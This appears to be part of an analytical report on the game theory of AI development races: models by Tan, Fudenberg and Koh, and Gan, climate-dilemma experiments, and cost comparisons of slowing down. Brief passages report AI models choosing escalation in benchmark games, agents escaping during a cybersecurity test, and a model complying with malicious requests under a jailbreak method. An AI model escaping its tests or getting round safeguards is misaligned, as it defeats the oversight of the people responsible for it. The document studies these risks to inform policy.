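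Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, takes the opposite view, that AI development has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. He gives a computer-checked proof that nobody holds back when the payoffs have this structure. He also ranks several problems on a "Tragedy Index", where the governance of transformative AI comes out worse than climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs. But he states his conclusion about AI conditionally, and the proof cannot show that the real race has these payoffs. That depends on whether a developer would still race if it were sure its rivals would stop.

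Katja Grace thinks the answer may well be no. In a 2023 essay for TIME, she pointed out that one side can get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, whereas here "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compares the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everybody could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first because Bob is clumsier. The comparison describes an assurance game well. It also shows that premise 5 is odd, because the careful sprinter helps only if sprinting makes Bob stay where he is, and otherwise the ice has to hold two runners.

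A strong reply in defense of the prisoner's dilemma is that each racer counts only the risk it adds to its rivals' risk. Suppose six developers each build a system with an independent 10% chance of killing everyone. The chance of disaster is 47%, but without the sixth developer it would still be 41%. The sixth weighs about 6 percentage points of extra risk against the whole value of being in the race. Each of the other five can make the same calculation, so all six may build even if they would all prefer that nobody did. As Bengio observed, each also gives too little weight to the risk it imposes on everybody else.

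Some people doubt that this distorts companies' decisions much, since their leaders and investors would also die in a catastrophe and would share in the benefits of success. Companies caught in such a trap would ask for limits on everyone while continuing to race, so one test is whether they do this. In September 2026, the heads of the leading American companies asked for a slowdown. That is some evidence for the trap, but a company that hoped to slow its rivals and keep going itself would make the same request, and Ma Jihua suspects that this is the motive.

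### Experiments with shared disasters

Economists and biologists have tested people's behaviour with games about climate change, in which a group risks losing money unless its members contribute enough to prevent a disaster. In the best-known of these studies, *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could contribute €0, €2 or €4 to a common account. If the group collected €120, everybody kept what they had left. If it fell short, each player lost the rest of their money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

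| Chance of losing everything | Average left after giving nothing, if the group fails | Left after giving a fair share, if the group succeeds | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

So people respond to the size of a shared danger. Judging by average earnings, the groups facing a 10% risk were right not to pay. But half of the groups facing a 90% risk also failed, even though success would have left each member with five times as much on average. A great danger made cooperation possible but not reliable, as one would expect in an assurance game.

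Players do better if they can tell each other their intentions. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students play in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1, and every chip earned €0.05 for each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and made nonbinding pledges of their own.

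Of the 20 groups that knew the target was 150, 18 reached it. In each of the two that failed, one player had contributed far less than promised. Ten of the 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten reached the target.

In another 20 groups, the players knew only that the target was between 100 and 200. None of these groups avoided the disaster. They proposed higher targets than the other groups but bought about 78 chips on average, compared with about 153. When the target was certain, 98% of players contributed at least as much as they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, most contributed less than they had pledged.

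Cooperation collapses because uncertainty about the target makes a chip worth less to its buyer than it costs. When the target is 150 and everybody is buying 15 chips, a player who skips one saves €1 but loses €15. When the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer pays €1 for that chip and gets €0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05, although the chip is worth €2 to the whole group. The uncertainty turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even though the disaster is just as bad.

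Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation would succeed if the uncertainty was small and fail if it was large, and their experiments strongly supported this. With the prices from 2012, the dividing line would be a range of about 16 chips, for example from 142 to 158. At that width, one more chip is worth its price to the person who buys it.

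This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before it becomes dangerous. A developer that goes slightly beyond its rivals probably adds a little risk without crossing a line that everyone can see. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists can never reduce uncertainty about the climate's threshold close enough to zero, and the uncertainty about AI seems at least as large. Still, people cooperate more when there is an uncertain threshold than when there is none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), which reviews these experiments.

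These games have an important limitation for the dispute about irreducible risk. *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change* explains that in the standard version, the risk vanishes once the group reaches its target. Barrett and Dannenberg's uncertain groups came closest to facing a remaining risk, since 150 chips would have left an even chance of disaster, but 200 chips would have removed it.

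Suppose that reaching the target in Milinski's game lowered the chance of losing everything from 90% to 30% instead of to zero. Each player in a successful group would keep €14 on average, compared with €4 for a player who gave nothing in a group that failed. Contributing together would be worthwhile as long as the remaining risk stayed below 80%. Real players might stop contributing at a lower risk, because the research on insurance and Russian roulette suggests that people overvalue removing a risk completely.

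The players were also students with equal resources and small sums at stake, and none of them could win anything by getting ahead of the others. Two governments competing for military dominance may well find it harder to cooperate.

### How AI models play these games

Governments and companies may increasingly ask AI for advice on such choices, or let it negotiate for them. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models, all older than the current generation, on 1,535 stories about dangerous situations. Each story has the structure of a simple game, and each model played against itself. In one story, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate.

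The models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of all the stories. In prisoner's dilemmas they averaged 47%, ranging from 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 98% for Claude Opus 4.5. In stag hunts, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, they averaged only 57%. GPT-5.2 did worse in stag hunts (31%) than in prisoner's dilemmas (59%). Its advice could start a race between two parties that would both have preferred to hold back.

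The models also answered differently when Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the numbers. In that version, the models made the self-interested choice about 91% of the time. An official who gives an AI adviser a table of payoffs may therefore get more aggressive advice than one who describes the same situation in words.

The most effective remedy was a trusted mediator who privately recommends an action to each side. In tests on six of the models, adding a mediator raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. Promises were less reliable. In games of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, models often drove straight on after hearing that their opponent would swerve. Crashes rose from 6% of games to 26% when the players could exchange messages, and to 38% when they could sign contracts.

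## Checking whether greater danger slows a race or speeds it up

In most of the last section's games, the players chose only once whether to race or hold back. A large enough shared loss made joint restraint possible in those games, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also derives cost thresholds at which a moratorium suits both rival states. But real developers can change course every month and react to each other. In one recent model that includes timing, a bigger catastrophe does not restrain the racers, while in another, a high enough danger rules out an endless race.

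### Tan's "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that could each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I and gets a system worth V if it turns out to be safe. The other state, the follower, receives a share S of that value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The system is safe with probability π. If it isn't, the disaster costs each state D. The expected payoffs are:

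leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

A state deploys once leading is at least as good as following. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when they are equal. That leaves the value of V at which a state will deploy:

trigger = I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

The size of the catastrophe, D, has disappeared. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

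Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state loses 8 points by deploying, the system is 80% likely to be safe, the winner takes everything and a disaster loses each state 100 points. The trigger is 10 points. If the system is worth 20, a state that deploys expects to lose 12 points (16 − 20 − 8), while a state that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 20. So both try to deploy first, although neither would lose anything if nobody deployed. The leader expects to gain from deploying only if the system is worth more than 35. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds, 10 to 35, the suicide region. If a disaster loses each state 300 points, the trigger stays at 10 and the upper end of the region rises to 85.

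In this version of the model, a bigger catastrophe doesn't make anyone deploy sooner. It only means that more of the deployments that would happen anyway are bad bets. The probability of a catastrophe, however, does affect the trigger. If the system were only 40% likely to be safe, the trigger would double to 20 points, because the winner would be less likely to enjoy the prize.

Danger does speed up the race when each side thinks it is the more careful one, as premise 5 claims. The disaster terms no longer cancel, and the leader gains an extra D × (own π − rival's π), which Tan calls the saviour premium. Suppose a state believes its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%. With D at 100, it would deploy even a worthless system, expecting to lose 28 points instead of 30. If the belief is correct, deploying lowers the risk. But both sides can believe they are the more careful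 one, and at least one must be wrong. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified building advanced AI by pointing to their rivals.

He therefore expects little from "warning shots", accidents bad enough to frighten people but not to end civilisation. An accident may raise everyone's estimate of D, but D doesn't affect the trigger. If each side thinks it is safer than its rival, the accident gives both sides a stronger reason to hurry.

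### Liability and prize-sharing

A planner who cared about both states would count the disaster twice and deploy only if V were above 60 points. Tan proposes two ways to raise the trigger to that level.

One is to make the leader liable for an unsafe deployment. The follower doesn't pay, so this cost doesn't cancel out. A liability of 100 points, equal to D, would raise the trigger to 35, and a liability of 2D would raise it to 60. Because there might be no court left to enforce this, Tan wants developers to deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. He admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. The rule is more useful for disasters that people would survive, and even a smaller deposit raises the trigger somewhat.

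However, his formula doesn't quite match his proposal. Under the formula, the leader pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, but under the proposal, an uncertified developer would lose its deposit even if its system were safe. With these numbers, a certain loss of 40 points deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 200, so the deposit needs to be only a fifth of what his rule implies. That is still far too much if the disaster is extinction.

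The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" that obliges the winner to pass on part of its gains. The share that raises the trigger to the planner's level is:

S = (1 − π)D ÷ [I + 2(1 − π)D]

This comes to about 42% in the example, or 47% if the disaster means losing 300 points. At 50%, nobody wants to go first, because the leader pays for the deployment and gets no more than the follower. Sharing would be hard to enforce, because Tan assumes that the winner gains overwhelming power over the loser, and such a winner could refuse.

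### A race in which firms can slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms adjust their speed continuously, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The hazard rate is zero as long as the more advanced firm is at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, the hazard rate is positive and may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

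A firm's profit grows at a rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrinks at a rate β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, equal progress raises both firms' profits. Firms discount future profits at a rate r. The hazard changes during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the safety level worth as much as it is under the changing hazard.

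Two cutoffs determine what the firms do. If both pace instead of racing, each gives up 1 − g of speed. This costs a firm (1 − g)α of profit growth, but its rival's equal slowdown gives back (1 − g)β. Pacing together is therefore better than racing together when the effective hazard is above:

(1 − g)(α − β)

A firm that slows beside a rival that keeps racing gets nothing back, so it loses the full amount. Slowing can pay even then if the effective hazard is above:

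(1 − g)α

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 1/2, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Can both firms racing forever be an equilibrium? | Can pacing be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | No | Yes |

These results are for strategies that depend only on current capability and safety levels. Strategies that also depend on past behaviour give a similar pattern, with some extra conditions.

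The example sets the effective hazard at 0.9, where both outcomes are possible. The leader is exactly at the safety level and slightly ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The table gives the leader's payoff per unit of its initial profit. The 0.370 figure comes from putting the example's numbers into Fudenberg and Koh's formula.

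| | Rival paces once it catches up | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader slows** | 0.370 | 0.3396 |
| **Leader races** | 0.3448 | 0.3448 |

The leader loses about 1.5% of its payoff by slowing if the rival never slows, and gains about 7% if the rival slows too. On these figures, the leader should slow if it thinks the rival is at least 17% likely to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh chose the numbers to illustrate the model, so 17% is not an estimate for any real company. But the example shows how racing can be an equilibrium even when a little trust would be enough to end it.

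Pacing also has to start early. If the firms are already far above the safety level, waiting for safety research to catch up means a long period of danger and lost growth. If the gap is large enough, even firms that follow the pacing strategy race forever. A high hazard therefore doesn't guarantee restraint when firms start too far above that level.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less speed. If the hazard above the safety level is a constant 0.45, it is too low for pacing when g is 0.5. If g rises to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and pacing becomes possible. So safety work can help even before it removes any particular danger. But when the hazard rises steadily with distance, endless racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research is almost as fast as the firms.

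### Hidden progress

Companies often have internal models that are more capable than anything they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag before a rival can see a firm's progress. Each firm paces itself until it sees that the other has started racing, and then races forever. Because of the lag, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds.

If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can continue with any lag. Between the two cutoffs, pacing continues only if the lag is short enough. The next table applies the formula to the same example, assuming the hazard is constant above the safety level.

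| Hazard above the safety level | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

With a lag of 0.61, a firm that cheats could secretly get far enough ahead to earn about 36% more profit than if its rival were level with it. The danger of the race that follows is just enough to deter this at a hazard of 0.9, but not at 0.6. Greater danger therefore lets firms tolerate more secrecy.

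Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by having outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, track progress inside the companies. The need for this is probably greater than in their model, where a system becomes dangerous only when its developer deploys it. The OpenAI agents that escaped during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 did their damage while the company was still testing them.

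In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a harsher case in which a firm can't restart after it stops. The danger comes only from developing the technology, so it ends when both firms have stopped. When one firm stops, the other learns of it after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes. In one example, the average delay can be as long as 15 units of time without creating this equilibrium when the hazard is 1, and as long as 35 when the hazard is 2, so here too slow news is less of a problem when the danger is greater.

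Faster news about whether a rival has stopped makes it less risky to stop first. But if the rival might be a fanatic who never stops, it also makes it more tempting to keep racing until the rival has definitely stopped. In another example, each firm puts the chance that its rival is not a fanatic at about 8%. The firms can agree to stop at the same moment if the average delay in news is above about 2.3 units. With a shorter delay, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, and the agreement collapses. One firm will stop first only if the delay is below about 0.6 units. Neither kind of stopping works between those two values, so partial transparency can be worse than either secrecy or near-instant news.

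Tan expects good monitoring to calm a race while the laggard is far from a usable system. But he worries that if the laggard sees its rival about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing, so he would combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

### Whether waiting makes anyone safer

Tan's model varies how bad a disaster would be, while Fudenberg and Koh's varies how likely it is. But the models differ mainly in what happens when one party waits.

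In Tan's comparison, if one state holds back, the other deploys at the same moment with a system just as likely to fail, so waiting changes who causes a disaster but not how likely it is. But Tan also assumes that π rises with time spent on safety research. Suppose that when one state holds back, deployment comes later and π has risen from 80% to 90%. The follower's expected loss from a disaster then falls from 20 points to 10, and the trigger rises from 10 points to 22.5. If a disaster instead means a loss of 300 points, the trigger rises to 47.5. The loss from a disaster no longer cancels out of the comparison, and a larger loss deters deployment more.

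Tan accepts this logic for nuclear weapons. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its rival refrains too, so a more destructive war makes both more reluctant to start one. With the same numbers, raising the loss from war from 100 to 300 would raise the threshold for striking first from 35 points to 85.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader directly lowers the hazard by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up. Slowing down helps because only the most advanced system counts toward the hazard and safety research keeps advancing. If two firms are level and one keeps racing, the other's pause does nothing to lower the hazard, as in Tan's model.

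The two models may describe different stages of the same race. Fudenberg and Koh's is more plausible while developers are still improving their systems and can change speed. Tan's is more plausible at the end, when two rivals have systems ready to launch and neither can delay the other. Tan answers Abraham and colleagues in a similar way, arguing that the countries in their model choose before the race begins, while those in his are already racing and take the rival's acceleration for granted. But that assumption is premise 4. Tan's result shows what follows if rivals keep going, so it is not evidence that they will.

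A newer model, in Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the value of delay. Three labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A month's delay lets safety researchers learn things that make later systems safer, but it adds a month of state risk from the systems already in use. With a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which Gan takes from a published scenario as an illustration, delay is well worth the added risk. If safety researchers learned nothing in that time, however, delay would only add exposure, and even labs bound by a common rule would not slow down.

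Gan's formulas also imply that greater danger slows the race. If the hazard doubles at every stage, a month's delay prevents twice as much of it, while the reward for arriving early stays the same. Conversely, labs speed up when safety research improves. If labs learned 25% more from each month of safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed. But they would respond by racing faster, which would offset about a quarter of that benefit and leave the chance at 66%.

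Gan's model supports Tan's view of the prize. If arriving first didn't improve a lab's chance of winning, Gan's labs would take 55 months instead of 18 and face a 12% risk instead of 75%. These figures depend heavily on the scenario, and Gan adjusted the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. Even so, the prize speeds up the labs in this model and greater danger slows them down, whereas in Tan's basic model the size of the danger has no effect on their speed.

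### Adding a risk that nobody can remove

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms face no hazard if they stay at the safety level. An irreducible risk can be added to the model as a constant hazard h that continues whatever the firms do. Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss this case, so what follows is an inference from their formulas.

A firm discounts profits at time t by a factor of e^(−rt). It also has only an e^(−ht) chance of surviving the irreducible hazard until then. Multiplying the two gives e^(−(r + h)t), so the hazard has exactly the same effect as raising the discount rate from r to r + h. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a higher discount rate can only weaken pacing or leave it unchanged. The worst hazards of a race come late, when the firms are furthest above the safety level, and a firm that may not last that long has less reason to avoid them.

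In their example, the hazard rises steadily with distance, and the effective hazard is 0.9. An irreducible hazard of 1 would reduce this to about 0.74, which is still above the lower cutoff of 0.5, so pacing would remain possible. The irreducible hazard would have to reach about 3.5, more than the firms' original discount rate, to rule pacing out.

If the hazard is constant above the safety level, adding an irreducible hazard doesn't change the cutoffs or the effective hazard, but firms can tolerate less secrecy. When that constant hazard is 0.9, an irreducible hazard of 1 shortens the longest safe lag from 0.61 to 0.44. In a similar calculation for *Racing to Ruin*, an irreducible hazard equal to the discount rate halves the longest safe delay, from 15 units to 7.5.

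So the argument that irreducible risk encourages racing has modest merit. Such risk encourages racing by making firms less patient, and better monitoring can offset this effect. The argument also applies only to danger that would continue if both firms stopped, such as danger from a third developer or a pandemic. In *Racing to Ruin*, where the danger ends once both firms stop, a higher hazard ends the race sooner.

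*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) makes a more general argument about risk and impatience by comparing a person's own risk of death with the risk of human extinction. A purely selfish person discounts the future equally for both. People who care about their descendants discount less for their own deaths, because their children will be there to enjoy what they leave behind, whereas extinction would leave no descendants to benefit. If the population is constant, a family that values all generations equally discounts each year by exactly the risk of extinction. A benefit due in 50 years then keeps about 95% of its value if the yearly risk is 0.1%, and about 61% if it is 1%.

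Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who recognise a higher risk of extinction become less willing to invest in preventing it. Their model shows only that extinction risk makes people less patient, and it includes no spending that could lower the risk. They acknowledge an exception for measures that people believe will reduce the danger, which covers effective safety work almost by definition. In Thorstad's calculation, for instance, halving this century's risk is worth the same however high the risk is. The paradox applies best to long-term projects that don't change the danger, and to safety work that pays off so late that humanity may already be extinct.

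Tan describes the paradox as complementary to his own result, which doesn't depend on how patient the players are.

### Telling the models apart

Company leaders' statements about a pause do little to show whether greater danger slows a race or speeds it up. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. He answered, "I think so," and Amodei agreed. Their answers are consistent with the middle range in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, but also with Tan's suicide region, where two states would prefer that nobody deployed and so would say the same thing.

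Behaviour is more informative, but only once the rival has caught up. Until then, it keeps going in both models when the leader slows down, so an official who sees a laggard continue after the leader has delayed a release can't yet tell which model fits. After catching up, Tan's rival deploys as soon as the prize is large enough, while a rival that follows the pacing strategy slows down too.

A developer can also test whether waiting makes its system safer. It could hold a model back for several months, continue safety work without making the model more capable, and ask independent auditors to test it before and after. If the results improve, delay reduces at least the kinds of failure auditors can detect. If they don't, Tan's assumption looks more realistic, and so does Gan's case in which delay only adds exposure.

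The value of coming second is easier to observe. If companies that reach a given capability a few months late still win many of the customers, the commercial prize is not winner-takes-all. In the example above, the follower's share had to be about 42% to prevent reckless deployment, so a few per cent of the market would not be enough. But market shares are a poor measure of military power, the prize that most worries governments.

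A serious accident would be a harsher test. Tan expects the race to continue at the same speed or faster afterward unless governments respond with liability or prize-sharing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint becomes more likely if companies conclude that the hazard is higher than they had thought. Observers would need to know how each company interpreted the accident, because a company that blamed a rival's carelessness might speed up even if it had become more afraid.

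## Weighing the cost of slowing down alone

Suppose premises 4 and 5 are both true, so that the rival keeps going whatever the careful party does, and is less careful or has worse aims. If the careful party slows down, its own system becomes safer, but the rival becomes more likely to finish first. A board or a government can compare these two effects with rough numbers.

### A break-even comparison

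The comparison needs five inputs: the careful party's chance of finishing first, its risk of catastrophe if it races, its risk if it slows down, the rival's risk, and the value v of a safe win by the rival. A safe win by the careful party counts as 1, and a catastrophe counts as 0 whoever causes it. The value of either choice is:

total = chance of finishing first × (1 − own risk) + chance the rival does × (1 − rival's risk) × v

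Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful party has a 70% chance of finishing first if it races and 50% if it slows down. Slowing down also cuts its own risk from 20% to 10%, while the rival's risk is 30%. With v at 0.8, racing is worth 0.56 + 0.168 = 0.728, and slowing down is worth 0.45 + 0.28 = 0.730. The last column of the table shows the case where both take care, each has a 10% risk, and the careful party keeps its 70% chance of finishing first.

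| Value of a safe win by the rival (v) | Race | Slow down alone | Both take care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.560 | 0.450 | 0.630 |
| 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.625 | 0.765 |
| 0.8 | 0.728 | 0.730 | 0.846 |
| 1 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.900 |

Racing is better than slowing down alone when v is below about 0.79, and worse above that. Joint care is better than either in every row, even for someone who thinks a rival's victory is worthless. The rival may not prefer joint care, because it has a 50% chance of winning if the careful party slows down alone and only 30% if both take care. With these numbers, it prefers joint care only if it values the careful party's safe win at more than about 0.44.

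Rearranging the formula shows what the careful party is trading. Slowing down alone is better if:

chance of finishing first if it races × fall in its own risk > fall in its chance of finishing first × (value of its careful win − value of the rival finishing first)

In the example where v is 0.8, the left side is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the right side is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.56) = 0.068. The claim that restraint lets someone worse win describes a real cost, but that cost is only the right side of the comparison.

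An irreducible risk that is the same for every builder doesn't affect the choice between racing and slowing down. If every system carried an extra 40% risk that no builder could remove, both totals would shrink by 40%, to 0.437 for racing and 0.438 for slowing down. Racing would still have the higher total when v is 0 and the lower total when v is 1, so the unavoidable danger is not a reason to race. Unavoidable risk matters to the choice only if the careful party can also bring about a world where nobody builds, or if the risk is larger for one builder than for another.

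### Estimating the lead

The chance of finishing first depends on the size of the lead and how much of it a delay would use up. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, put the gap for open-weight models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a paper on competition with China, put the American lead at "at least several months".

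These figures cover only released models, and developers on both sides may have better ones that they keep private. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are starting to hold back their better models, which would make comparisons with open-weight models overstate the American lead. Stronger unreleased American models would make those comparisons understate it. An American company's lead is also shorter than the country's if its nearest rival is another American company, as it usually is.

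Converting a lead in months into a probability of finishing first requires a guess about how unpredictable the rest of the race is. Suppose a developer has a six-month lead, and the gap between its finishing date and its rival's follows a bell curve centered on six months with a standard deviation of 11.5 months. The developer then has a 70% chance of finishing first. If it gives up all six months, its chance falls to 50%, as in the example.

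Shorter delays reduce the chance of finishing first by much less. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks in November 2026. If a delay of that length used up six weeks of the invented lead, the chance of finishing first would fall from 70% to about 66%. With v at 0.8, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the developer's own risk from 20% to about 18.4%. A developer whose lead was only three months would also lose four or five percentage points. The length of the delay therefore matters more here than the size of the lead, though any delay would reduce the chance of finishing first by less if the race were less predictable.

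Racing may also produce a smaller lead than it seems to. A rival that can steal a finished model, or train its own model on the leader's outputs, can catch up with a fast leader almost as easily as with a slow one. In that case, a developer that slows down to improve its security could end up with a longer lead than one that doesn't.

### The cost of safety rules

People who warn about losing to China often object to safety rules that fall far short of a pause. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander calculated the cost of laws like California's SB 53, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find.

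Two nonprofits that run similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander assumed a company would spend $25 million on the same work. He compared this with a training cost of $25 billion or more for a future model, which puts the tests at about 0.1% of the total. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the real figure nearer to 1%. He added another 1% for rules that activists might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

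He estimated that the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, so an extra cost of 2% would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 times. He equated a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. If equal proportional losses of computing power shorten the lead by equal amounts of time, the rules would shorten it by three to six days. In the bell-curve example, that lowers the chance of finishing first by less than one percentage point, so cutting the developer's risk by about 0.2 percentage points would be enough to justify the rules.

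Selling advanced chips to China would matter far more. Alexander cited a projection that it could reduce the American advantage to about two times. By the same conversion, going from ten times to two would shorten the American lead by eight to seventeen months. He noted that some prominent opponents of safety rules supported the sales, which suggests that the race with China was not their main reason for opposing the rules.

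Safety rules could even lengthen the lead. Rules on data-centre security make it harder for spies to steal models, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. Alexander concluded that it was too early to know whether the rules' overall effect on the race was positive or negative.

His estimate is rough, and he considered that it might be ten times too low. But even a 20% increase in training costs would take only about one to two months off a lead of one to two years. The estimate doesn't cover stronger measures, such as stopping for half a year or defending a model against the best-resourced spy agencies, so an official should not use it to argue that those would also take little time off the lead.

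### Estimating each party's risk

The benefit of slowing down depends on how much safer the careful party's system becomes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives several reasons to expect it to be safer. Building advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, and a race takes time and money away from safety research. Racing also encourages secrecy and may lead programmers to loosen restraints.

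Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that racing leaves less time to learn from each generation of AI. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation and use it as a research assistant before a more dangerous one replaces it. Safety tests are also much less useful in a race, because a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop gains little by learning that it should.

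Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need capable systems to study, so slowing development also slows safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this. But they point out that many precautions are political, such as laws, or treaties to stop the loser of a race from starting a war. They add that developing AI faster doesn't speed up legislatures or negotiators much.

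A board can test its estimate by asking what its researchers would do with the extra months. If nobody can name the work, the board's own equivalents of the 20% and 10% in the example are probably equal, and slowing down alone would give up part of the lead for nothing.

The rival's risk is harder to estimate, and a party that wants to race has a motive to exaggerate it. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese labs it criticises, reports that only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. This is good evidence that the DeepSeek model was easier to misuse, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers are more likely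 to lose control of an AI.

The rival's risk may also depend on what the careful party does. If slowing down let the rival relax and cut its risk from 30% to 25%, the value of slowing down would rise from 0.73 to 0.75. If the careful party instead lost influence as it fell behind, and the rival's risk rose to 35%, the value would fall to 0.71, which is less than the value of racing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants became more careless when they were losing. If real developers behave the same way, a careful party that races ahead makes its rival more dangerous. Raising the rival's risk to 40% only in the racing case would lower the value of racing from 0.728 to 0.704. But real developers may behave differently from laboratory participants, who have no shareholders or armies. The result also applies equally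 to a careful party that slows down and falls behind, which could then become more careless itself.

### What the rival's victory would be worth

The value v corresponds to 1 minus the "enmity" in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Advocates of racing usually set v low because they expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that coming first would be enough to secure this advantage. They suggest that an AI at level 30 might overpower rivals at level 15, but perhaps not rivals at level 29. Those behind could also steal the leading model, sabotage the project or attack its data centres before the leader was ready.

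AI might start improving itself so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one. But this would also make people more likely to lose control of it, and then no country would dominate the others.

Anthropic is much more worried about a Chinese victory, although its paper is not a reply to theirs. It expects advanced AI to let an authoritarian government automate surveillance and repression that now require human enforcers. It agrees that there may be no point at which one side has conclusively won, but thinks a country can still gain a great deal from a temporary lead, for example by being the first to have an AI that finds weaknesses in other countries' software. The lead may also grow if each generation of AI helps to build the next.

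So doubts about world domination are a good reason not to put v near 0, but they don't justify putting it near 1. If Anthropic gave a figure, it might be 0.5, and racing alone would then be better than slowing down alone in the example. But Anthropic also wants to avoid a neck-and-neck race, which it expects would make companies on both sides skip safety measures. It would rather use export controls to build a lead of 12 to 24 months, which could allow a good deal of caution. Such controls would also weaken its Chinese competitors.

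Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out their argument as a game between two countries. They change one payoff at a time, and the table shows one country's payoffs.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | The rival races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the added danger | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

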